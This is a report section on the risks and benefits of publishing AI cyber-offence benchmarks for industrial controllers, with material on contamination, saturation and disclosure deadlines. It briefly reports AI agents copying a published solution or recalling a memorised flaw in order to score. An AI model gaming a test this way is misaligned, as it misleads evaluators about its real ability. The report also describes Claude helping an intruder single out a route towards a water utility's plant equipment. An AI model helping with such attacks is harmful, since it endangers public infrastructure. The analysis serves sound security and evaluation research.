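When Zhuo and colleagues gave six models public write-ups in which human players explain how they solved a challenge, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. An edited trajectory is much like a write-up, so publishing one could help others produce more training data from the same suite. When the researchers varied details such as file locations between attempts, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges instead of 169. The same kind of variation makes it harder for a model to pass a test from memory, so a change made to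 protect a test can also make it better training material.

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a much larger model and achieved a bigger gain. It turned public records of software flaws into tasks in which the model has to find an input that triggers the flaw. A program checks each input, which succeeds only if it crashes the software before the official fix but not after. Training Qwen 3.5 on successful trajectories from another model, GLM 5.2, raised its score on CyberGym, a benchmark of the same kind, from 29.6% to 58.1%, above GLM 5.2's own score of 43.3%. However, the training and test tasks were very similar, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

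AI developers train models in this way too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model of the same name, describes training agents on a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed software flaws. The check for whether an agent has triggered the right flaw also provides the training reward, and the report warns that wrong verdicts corrupt the training. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in CTF-Dojo, which checks that the model found the flag but not how. Accurate scoring code may be the most valuable part of the suite for training a model, though it is of little use in a direct attack.

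All these experiments used ordinary software or puzzles, so they don't show how much a model would learn from an industrial benchmark. PLCBench has only four simulated processes, far fewer than the 274 challenges behind CTF-Dojo's training data. A model trained on PLCBench might learn to attack those four processes and little else. A program that could generate thousands of different simulated plants would be a bigger concern.

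Training a large model is expensive (Yang and colleagues used 256 specialised processors), but the team released its trained model, so anyone who downloads it gets the skill without paying for the training. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that researchers should not openly publish a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself. If that is right, they should also hesitate to publish a suite that others could easily use to train one.

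### Drawing attention to a method

A description alone is sometimes enough to prompt someone to build a system. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's abilities and risks, described tests by ARC Evals, the predecessor of the evaluation organisation METR. The developer of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps, later told ARC Evals that this description had inspired him.

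ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because developers had already built another tool, LangChain, independently. It still removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses from its next report. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall, but some reviewers had significant concerns.

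Redactions of this kind would not have prevented Auto-GPT, because its author needed only the idea. The idea of using AI against industrial controllers is already public, and US agencies have warned about it. A new benchmark could still draw attention to something more specific, such as a controller that is unusually easy for agents to manipulate.

### What limits attackers now

A benchmark helps only if it removes an obstacle that is actually holding an attacker back. Recent incidents show that these obstacles vary.

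Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies link to Iran has disrupted programmable logic controllers at water, energy and government sites. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies, describes how the attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to reach badly configured controllers over the internet, without needing an exploit. A few victims lost money and had their operations interrupted, and some of the attackers' changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. A published benchmark would have given the attackers little help because they already had professional tools for the equipment.

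An unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. One victim was Monterrey's water utility. For its report *AI in the Breach*, the industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion and found no sign that the intruder knew much about industrial systems. Claude had received no background on such systems, but it recognised a server on the utility's office network as a route towards the plant's equipment and singled it out as a valuable target. The attempt to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got any further.

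Dragos concluded that the AI models had made the attack faster but had not contributed new methods of industrial attack, since the techniques came from public sources. The intruder also did not know enough to recognize what the server was for, and a general-purpose model supplied that knowledge. A benchmark's introductory task texts would have added little to what the model provided.

Knowing how to damage the physical process seems to be scarcer. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues this from the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly 40 incidents in the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder understood the refrigeration system well enough to destroy its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants, by contrast, deleted itself because of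 a programming error, and its authors had barely written the part meant to cause damage.

Two contrasting cases cannot establish a general rule, but PLCBench supports the argument. Many of the agents tested in it could change a setting but could not keep the process in a dangerous state. A benchmark that explained how to damage a common type of industrial machine would therefore supply knowledge that many attackers lack.

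Attackers are also using AI to close such gaps themselves. In their August 2026 advisory on Siemens PLCs, the NSA, CISA, FBI and other agencies reported that attackers were using AI and public information to write attack scripts. The agencies believe that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time required. They base this judgement on observed activity, mainly reconnaissance and testing, rather than a controlled comparison. Siemens told the trade publication Smart Industry that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities in its controllers, only new ways of exploiting poor configuration or insecure operation (*U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*).

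### Grid attacks costing $10 billion and $100 billion

GovAI concluded that the main obstacle to very large attacks is operational capacity. It considered two ways of causing $100 billion in damage through the US power grid: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascading blackout and then keeping the power off. Either would require coordinating many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. A set of functions for opening circuit breakers would not give an attacker that capacity.

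This analysis implies that publishing a benchmark would do little to make a $100 billion attack more likely, whoever the attacker is. A low-skilled group would still lack nearly everything else it needed. GovAI adds that an AI system that could make up for those gaps would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside a war. It is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

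GovAI considers a $10 billion attack "qualitatively easier" and suggests that this level may be more useful for deciding when to introduce safeguards. At this level, a benchmark could matter more to groups of intermediate skill. An organised criminal gang or a less capable state might be able to enter utility networks and sustain an operation but have few industrial specialists. Such a group is in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

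The same group could also use the material for a much smaller attack, such as interrupting one town's water supply, which needs only one target and far less coordination. For most benchmark teams, the 2026 attacks on exposed PLCs are therefore a better guide to the likely harm than a national blackout.

### How much publication adds

Publication may add little to what attackers can already do. They can reach poorly protected controllers with the manufacturers' own software, and AI models can write scripts from public documentation. PLCBench showed that a strong model can often rediscover withheld commands. A benchmark that starts inside the plant's network also does not help anyone get in. As models improve, they will need less help from published material, so publication should help attackers less.

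The argument that publication helps attackers a lot starts with those who do not use the best models. Someone who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring can run a downloadable model privately. Qwen 3.5 models, which are downloadable, improved sharply both with CritBench's tools and with CyberFactory training. A good suite could provide both tools and training tasks. The benefit to attackers could also last for years, because plants replace their equipment slowly and nobody can recall a published file. Forescout also warns that as AI makes exploits easier to adapt, an attacker could target many related devices at once.

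The evidence suggests that attackers gain little from directly reusing a published benchmark, at least if the team withholds working attacks and data from real plants. Attackers in the 2026 incidents managed with ordinary software and general-purpose models. Investigators did not trace any of those incidents to a published benchmark, although they would struggle to tell if a model had learned from one.

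Publication could plausibly help an attacker much more if they use the benchmark to train a model. CTF-Dojo and CyberFactory show that this kind of training works on other kinds of task, but neither the FBI's incident reports nor Forescout's experiment shows whether it would work for industrial attacks. A large suite with varied plants and reliable scoring therefore deserves more caution than its files would individually.

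### Measurements that would settle the question

A randomised trial could measure how much direct reuse of a benchmark helps an attacker. Two groups of participants would receive public manuals, ordinary tools and the same AI model, and one group would also receive the parts of the benchmark proposed for release. Everyone would then attack a simulated plant whose controller and process do not appear in the benchmark. The researchers would record how many participants brought the plant into an unsafe state, how long they took and how much expert help they needed. They would run the trial separately for office-network specialists and industrial engineers, because the two professions lack different skills.

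Research in biology shows why the trial has to measure the physical effect. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 participants worked in a laboratory, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. A convincing plan for attacking a water plant would likewise be weak evidence that its author could carry it out.

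Such a trial would have to be large. If the benchmark raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Few teams could recruit that many. Researchers could start with AI agents, which are cheaper to test, and then run smaller human trials on the parts of the benchmark that helped the agents most.

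Testing whether the industrial suite would help an attacker train a model requires a separate experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a downloadable model on the suite and another on the same amount of public capture-the-flag material. They would keep both copies in an isolated laboratory and test them on controllers and processes absent from both sets of training material. If the copy trained on the suite did no better, the suite's makers would have less reason to withhold the tasks and scoring code. If it did much better, they should guard those parts as carefully as a working attack.

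## Estimating what is lost by keeping a benchmark private

Even when keeping a benchmark private protects the public, it prevents outsiders from checking the test, correcting it or running it on other models. Few industrial benchmarks have been public for long, so most of the documented benefits of openness come from tests of ordinary software.

### What open release makes possible

With a public test, a second team can find out how much a score depends on the first team's setup. Two teams tested the same five models on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports success rates from 44% to 94% for these models. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* also tested a sixth model, and reports that the median model of the six found the secret string in only 36% of attempts. The teams used different agent software and spending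 limits, and in at least one attempt in the lower-scoring study, the agent could not reach the system it had to attack. Someone who had seen only one set of results would not know how much they could vary.

Outsiders can also correct a public test. SEC-bench Pro asks models to find known flaws in JavaScript engines, the programs that run the code in web pages. Its public scoring program is meant to check whether a model found the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company found the program too inaccurate, used a second AI agent to audit each attempt, and reported the improvement to the test's maintainer.

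Owners of private tests find faults too. In one of OpenAI's private biology tests, the name of a software setting revealed how many of the five options were correct, and some versions of the model detected this. OpenAI discovered the problem by reading the transcripts and retired the test. Outsiders could not have found the fault, and they know about it only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Models from different developers are easiest to compare when everyone can run the same test. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) compared nine models from six developers on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Each model had the same tools and at most 300 turns. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the flaws. None of the eight public models did so with these shared tools, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5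 succeeded on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own agent software.

Small groups can afford this kind of work. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, a team of three, paid between $30 and $95 in model fees for a full run of Cybench, excluding two models that refused nearly every task. They also ran BOTS, a public exercise in which the model searches security logs to investigate simulated intrusions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on it, with 94% of the available points against 81% for GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 was the best attacker. Attack scores alone would therefore mislead a utility choosing a model to help its security staff.

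There seems to be no published account of a plant operator using an offensive suite to make such a choice. A small water utility would probably rely on a consultant or a university to run one. Lee and Brumley propose another use: defenders could give a model each new report of a flaw, see how far it gets towards a working attack, and fix the most exploitable flaws first. They do not report anyone doing this.

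Open tests also let outsiders check the scores that developers report for their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives scores on a private test of browser attacks. Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. According to a footnote, a limit on the number of turns had lowered Sol's score, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which reduces Astra's lead to about threefold. OpenAI deserves credit for the footnote, but nobody outside the company could have found the problem by rerunning the test.

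A public test is only a partial check if outsiders cannot get the model to attempt it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. After OpenAI verified the team's account, Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although the team warns that other conditions may have changed between runs. Lee and Brumley could test Mythos Preview only under an agreement with Anthropic.

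### How publication wears out a test

A model may score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the tasks or answers, a problem called contamination. BOTS has been public since 2017, so Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by asking six models the BOTS questions without the logs or any tools. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still earned between 50% and 55% of the points, while the other three earned between 13% and 18%.

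Some answers may be easy to guess, and the check cannot show how a model got the rest right. Still, if a model earns half the points in an investigation without seeing any evidence, those points don't show that it can investigate. Running the same check on an industrial suite would take little work. The CritBench team, for example, could ask models its 60 questions about configuration files and network traffic without supplying the files.

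*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites results from CTFusion, a benchmark that uses new tasks from live security competitions. Agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an older public set but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live challenges may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

A test can wear out without any contamination, simply because models improve until the best ones all get similar scores. This is called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it in 60 text-based benchmarks by comparing the best and fifth-best scores on each:

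R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ expected random error in that difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 0 when the top five models' scores clearly differ and near 1 when chance could explain the differences. Keppler and colleagues tested five models on CritBench with its tools. The models scored between 56.5% and 95.1%, which gives an index of about 0.01. If five newer models all scored between 93% and 97%, the index would be about 0.86, and CritBench would be little help in identifying the best one.

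Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. They found no clear sign that keeping the test data private helped. Only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence, but it makes sense because models can get better even when secrecy keeps the answers out of their training data. OpenAI has retired both a private set of capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, a public test, because its models had saturated them.

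### Why GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 39%

ExploitBench was saturated within months. Lee and Brumley's paper is dated May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by early September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company built a second version from newer flaws because it was concerned about contamination. OpenAI's announcement of the model confirms the scores on both versions.

| | Public ExploitBench | OpenAI's internal version |
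|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 known flaws in V8 | 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed in June–August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff |
| Target | V8 outside a full browser | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| Goal | Up to 16 steps towards running code of the model's choosing | Running code of the model's choosing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

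In the public version, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the official fix, but no working attack. The 16 steps begin with reaching the faulty code and end with running code of the model's choosing. OpenAI combined five attempts at each flaw, so one complete success earned full marks.

One task gives direct evidence that memorisation helped. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to run its code. Lee and Brumley designed the scoring to resist memorisation by changing memory addresses between rounds, and in their own tests this defeated 429 attacks that relied on fixed addresses. But changing addresses does not stop a model from remembering a different flaw. OpenAI accepts that contamination may have inflated the result.

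However, the second test is harder in several ways, so the gap of 61 percentage points is not a measure of memorisation. The second test includes official browser releases, and OpenAI says that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a model to run its own code under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. With so few flaws, each one is worth five percentage points.

The scoring probably differs too. OpenAI describes the second result as a rate of running code, and 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, not a whole number, so the figure looks like an average over repeated attempts. The public score counts the best of five. If Astra had a 39% chance on each attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 92% of the time. The real figure would be lower if some flaws were much harder than others, but the example shows that the same skill can produce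 very different scores under the two methods.

Astra can also do well on material it has not seen. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, using 262 files made from 19 privately written programs. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt. SRE-Bench tests a different skill from attacking a browser, so this result does not settle the question. A fairer comparison would score the old and new flaws the same way and include human experts' ratings of how difficult each one is.

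### How agents obtained their answers

The August 2026 study *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examined how models reached correct answers. Its team ran six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four public benchmarks (Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and Cybench), producing 1,435 attempts. Software searched each trajectory for where the secret string first appeared and checked whether the agent had carried out an attack before that point. Two AI models judged the trajectories separately. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had earned its answer and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had not shown an attack.

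Agents found the string in 1,056 attempts. The main results use one judge's verdicts:

| How the agent got the answer | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

About one success in six therefore overstated the agent's skill. The share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. When the team counted only answers that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed. That stricter count understates skill, since it also rejects answers an agent reached by sound reasoning.

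Of the 171 unsupported answers, 151 came from challenges that exposed the string without an attack. Only 17 came from memory or from looking up a solution. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the answer.

Secrecy would have prevented few of these false successes. Most came from badly built tasks, which outsiders can find and repair if the tasks are public. But the figure of 17 probably undercounts contamination, because an agent that remembered a method from its training data and then carried out the attack would count as having solved the task on its own.

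Industrial benchmarks that measure a physical effect are probably less vulnerable to exposed answers. PLCBench, for example, has no secret string for an agent to find, although a model could still reproduce a memorized attack.

### Protecting the measurement and protecting the public

People may withhold a test to keep its scores meaningful or to keep attack material away from criminals. These aims often lead to different decisions.

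| Material | Would publication spoil the test? | Would publication endanger people? |
|---|---|---|
| New questions about an invented substation | Yes | Hardly |
| Tasks based on flaws that nobody has fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Working attacks on old controllers, from a test that every model now passes | No, it is already worn out | Yes |
| An old quiz based on public manuals | No, if models already know the answers | Hardly |

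SRE-Bench uses privately written programs to keep its measurements valid. Publishing its answers would probably put few people at risk, but it would ruin the test. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, all but one of the 22 challenges use previously unknown flaws in real software, so OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected products while it reports the flaws to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix the flaws, there will be less safety reason for secrecy, but OpenAI may still want to hide the tasks from future models.

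Running tests on real products can create this safety problem. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, describes results from the company's private test suite. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, and some may still be present in systems people are using.

A test that no longer distinguishes between models can remain dangerous for much longer if it concerns industrial equipment. Suppose a university has a suite of working attacks on a controller from the 1990s, and every current model passes it. The suite no longer helps anyone compare models, but the attacks could still work at plants that have kept the controller. A team should therefore review the hazards again when it retires a test, rather than assume that a perfect score makes the test safe to publish.

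The two aims also call for keeping the material from different people. The team with the invented substation could safely show its questions to any utility that agreed not to post them, but it should keep them from anyone collecting training data. An AI developer could use the old controller attacks to check that its model refuses to help, but they should not be on a public website. Canary strings (marker text that helps developers exclude a test from training data) and encrypted answers protect the measurement but do little to stop a person from using an attack.

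### Who pays for secrecy

If only large developers and governments can see a test, smaller developers cannot compare their models on it, and independent researchers cannot check it for mistakes. Utilities have to rely on the results that the test's owner chooses to publish. The owner decides whether to keep the test private but loses little by doing so, because it keeps full access.

OpenAI's results for its internal browser test cover only two models, both its own. Lee and Brumley's public test included models from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, which an outside team could run without asking OpenAI. Attackers can run downloadable models unmonitored, so a private test that leaves such models out may miss the ones that matter most to defenders.

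Outsiders can still benefit from a private benchmark. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's internal browser test, and OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers. A government body could also test many developers' models and publish the scores without publishing the tasks. Nobody seems to have measured how much researchers, utilities and smaller developers lose when a test is private, so a team has to estimate the loss from what each group could no longer do.

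If a benchmark uses a simulated water plant, outsiders need both the simulation and the scoring code to test a new model. Withholding only the working attacks would limit them much less, because an independent expert could run the attacks privately and confirm that the tasks are possible.

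## How long to hold back: disclosure of industrial control system vulnerabilities

Keeping part of a benchmark private is less of a problem for outsiders if they know when they will be able to see it. Security researchers have long set such dates for software flaws. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the manufacturer and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Several AI benchmark teams have adopted this method. It suits a test of attacks on industrial equipment only if someone can use the waiting time to make plants safer.

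### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain network message makes a water plant's PLC stop its pumps. The researcher can write to the PLC's manufacturer or go through a coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between researchers and manufacturers. Two of the best known are CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. A case handled by CERT/CC normally goes like this:

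1. The researcher reports the flaw. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case.
2. CERT/CC contacts the manufacturer and plans to publish about 45 days later.
3. The manufacturer develops a patch, which CERT/CC may help to test. They also alert other companies that build the faulty software into their own products.
4. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends the manufacturer and the researcher a draft of its advisory, the public notice about the flaw.
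5. On the agreed date, they publish advisories explaining the problem and how to fix or contain it. The flaw also has a CVE number by then, an identifier that lets plant operators look it up in a public catalogue.

If the manufacturer never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder and publishes anyway. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends publishing without a patch on the grounds that researchers who see no responsible way to disclose a vulnerability often feel they have to go public to force the manufacturer to act.

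Before the public learns about the flaw, CERT/CC may tell trusted parties who can help with a solution. These can include critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk, so a water utility might have time to disconnect the PLC from outside networks before attackers read about the flaw.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* follows similar steps and explicitly covers industrial control systems. Before publication, CISA may work with the manufacturer to give customers time to obtain, test and apply a fix. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), slides from an electric-vehicle charging group, describes a process in which a laboratory can check patches and workarounds if the manufacturer or researcher stops cooperating. The coordinators also allow time for rollout when they set the deadline.

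### How long manufacturers get

CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day rule in October of that year, and its current policy still uses it. CISA has no fixed date, although people sometimes attribute the same rule to it. It may publish from day 45 if the manufacturer does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable. Otherwise, it considers the possible effect on critical infrastructure, the available protections and how long customers will need to test and install a patch.

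Google's security research team, Project Zero, gives manufacturers longer. Under its *90+30 policy*, a manufacturer has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. For example, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then, unless the manufacturer has obtained a grace period of up to 14 days.

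Specialists in industrial equipment do not necessarily wait longer. Dragos gives manufacturers 28 days to acknowledge a report and publishes 90 days after the first report, with rare extensions. It considers this enough time to produce either a patch or advice on reducing the risk. Producing either is much easier than installing a patch on every controller.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than to the public. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. The duty also covers products that were on the market before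 the act's main requirements begin in December 2027, so it applies to many older controllers. The act does not specify when researchers should publish flaws that nobody has exploited.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Two organisations that use AI to find large numbers of flaws shortened their deadlines in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls Project Zero's 90+30 policy "clearly insufficient". AI makes it more likely that several people, including criminals, will find the same flaw. It also helps attackers work out what the manufacturer fixed by comparing the product before and after a patch. Silvanovich argues that they can now do this so quickly that the 30 days after a patch may give users a false sense of secrecy.

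Google Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate every case. It will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, 2026). It will also end the separate period for installing patches (EconoTimes, *Google Project Zero Sets 30-Day Vulnerability Disclosure Deadline for 2028*, 2026).

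Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. The new deadlines apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a manufacturer that is making progress may get another 14 days.

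| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Probably sooner |
| CISA | No fixed date; possible from day 45 if the manufacturer does not cooperate | May change the timetable |
| Dragos | 90 days, with rare extensions | Not stated |
| Project Zero, until February 2027 | 90 days, plus 30 days after a timely patch | 7 days, plus 30 days after a timely patch |
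| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days, depending on severity | 7 days |

Google and Anthropic disagree about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, and longer if the patch is unusually hard to deploy. If Silvanovich is right about the speed of attackers, this wait achieves little. The argument is weaker for controllers than for browsers and other widely studied software, since Forescout's researchers needed many hours and expert help to adapt an existing exploit to a related PLC, even with an AI model. For controllers, a delay may still hold back less skilled attackers.

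Finding flaws faster does not mean that anyone can fix them faster. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. The backlog is large, although many of the reports were recent and some may have been mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to developers without an outside check. Commercial software has a similar problem. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported that Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a record, and its customers had to decide which fixes to install first.

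A large backlog also makes a deadline harder to enforce. About three weeks after Anthropic opened its public list of findings, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit but were still unpublished. Another 168 were due to reach the limit within a month. Anthropic later gave developers 30 more days to deal with overdue serious flaws, according to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish those that remain unfixed under the new policy.

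The same report makes an exception for some flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that manufacturers may be unable to fix these within 30 or 45 days, and it will negotiate a timetable for them. Industrial equipment may therefore keep a longer deadline while deadlines for ordinary software shrink.

Longer secrecy has its own risks, however. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with the NSA and agencies in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan, warns that attackers may find a flaw independently during a long embargo. A leak also becomes more likely as more people learn of the flaw, which is a problem for industrial equipment because warning every affected utility could mean telling hundreds of people.

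### Why patches reach plants slowly

An office computer can install an update overnight, but a controller that runs a chemical process may have to stop while an engineer updates it, and the update could change how the process behaves. Operators therefore tend to test patches carefully and install them during a planned shutdown.

For *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017), Brandon Wang and colleagues followed more than 100,000 industrial devices visible on the internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure, so most were still running the old version two months after attackers could have read about the flaw. The figure is old and leaves out equipment on closed plant networks. The owners of that equipment may be more careful about security, but they may also feel less urgency to patch it.

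Sometimes the patch has not yet reached the manufacturer's product. Project Zero's Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the developers of a software component have fixed a flaw but companies that use it have not passed on the fix. Anthropic's published findings include a serious flaw in open62541, an open-source library for OPC UA, a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data. A fix in the library protects a plant only after the equipment manufacturer includes it in an update and the plant installs that update.

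For example, a researcher reports a PLC flaw on 1 March and publishes it 90 days later, on 30 May, by which time the manufacturer has a patch ready. A plant that uses the PLC has just finished its annual maintenance and will not shut down again until 1 April of the following year. The table shows how long the plant would run with a publicly known flaw under different disclosure deadlines, assuming no leap year.

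| Deadline | Publication date | Days from publication to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 31 March | 366 |
| 45 days | 15 April | 351 |
| 90 days | 30 May | 306 |
| 90 days, plus 30 for installation | 29 June | 276 |

None of these deadlines comes close to covering the plant's maintenance cycle, which would require the researcher to keep the flaw secret for 396 days. A 90-day deadline already leaves the plant exposed for about ten months, and cutting it to 30 days adds two more.

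But it does not follow that a 396-day embargo would be safer. An attacker could find the flaw during that time, and an operator who had heard nothing would have no reason to look for an attack. Once the operator knows about the flaw, they can restrict access to the PLC, even if they cannot patch it. If the daily risks are small, the plant's total risk is approximately:

risk with publication after 90 days = 90s + 306m

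risk with secrecy until the shutdown = 396s

Here s is the daily chance of a successful attack while the flaw is secret, and m is the daily chance after publication, once the operator has put temporary protections in place. Publication is better for this plant only if m is smaller than s. With invented values of 0.01% for s and 0.005% for m, publication reduces the total risk from about 4.0% to 2.4%. If m is 0.02% instead, publication raises the total risk to about 7.0%.

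AI raises s by making independent discovery more likely, and raises m by making published flaws easier to exploit. Silvanovich's argument for shorter deadlines is therefore strongest where users can protect themselves quickly. For a plant with no firewall and nobody to install one, a shorter deadline could make matters worse. Telling operators privately before publication would help in either case, if the information did not leak.

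### Three disclosures of industrial flaws

In May 2011, Dillon Beresford of the testing company NSS Labs was due to describe flaws in Siemens controllers at a conference in Dallas. Siemens and the US Department of Homeland Security worried about the consequences, and a protection Siemens had proposed did not work. Beresford voluntarily withdrew the talk and presented the research at the Black Hat conference that August, about eleven weeks later.

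The delay gave Siemens time to improve some of its newer equipment, but it could not solve the larger problem. Beresford had shown that several controllers would accept commands that an attacker had recorded and sent again. He had also found a fixed password in the S7-300, a controller family that Zhou and colleagues used in PLCBench and that attackers were targeting in August 2026. Eleven weeks was long enough to help with a patch, but it was a very small fraction of the time this equipment stays in use.

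Digital Bond, a small industrial security consultancy, had lost patience with private reporting. In January 2012 its Project Basecamp team presented flaws in controllers from several major manufacturers without warning the manufacturers first. The team also released modules for Metasploit, a free penetration testing toolkit, so that anyone could demonstrate some of the attacks. Digital Bond's founder, Dale Peterson, argued that manufacturers would have learned nothing new from another private report. They had known for years, he said, that their equipment was insecure by design, meaning it accepted commands without checking who sent them.

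Peterson hoped for a "Firesheep moment". Firesheep was a 2010 browser extension that let people take over strangers' accounts on shared wireless networks, and it helped push large websites towards encryption. In response to Project Basecamp, US authorities issued alerts and manufacturers corrected some individual bugs. But website owners could turn on encryption from their own servers, while controller manufacturers would have needed new protocols, new products and customers willing to replace working equipment.

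Ten years later, Forescout found many of the same weaknesses. Its OT:ICEFALL project, published in June 2022, described 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers, including poor authentication and insecure firmware updates. About three-quarters of the affected product families had some form of security certification. Forescout worked with CISA and other coordinators before publishing. The findings received CVE numbers, which design weaknesses often had not received in the past, and this helped operators identify affected equipment. But many of the products had no simple patch, so the main advice was to isolate them and monitor their network traffic.

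The three cases show that a short delay works better for an ordinary bug than for a weakness in the design. They also suggest separating the warning from the attack code. Operators needed to know that a controller accepted unauthenticated commands, but most did not need a program that sent those commands. The cases do not show that one form of disclosure is best, because the researchers studied different equipment and nobody knows what would have happened if Digital Bond had waited 90 days.

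### Whether deadlines make manufacturers act

Deadlines have a good economic justification. When a flaw leads to an attack, customers bear much of the losses, so a manufacturer has less reason to hurry than society would like. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) models this problem. Immediate publication exposes customers before a patch exists, while a promise of permanent secrecy lets the manufacturer delay. A deadline can push the manufacturer to act sooner and still leave time to develop a patch.

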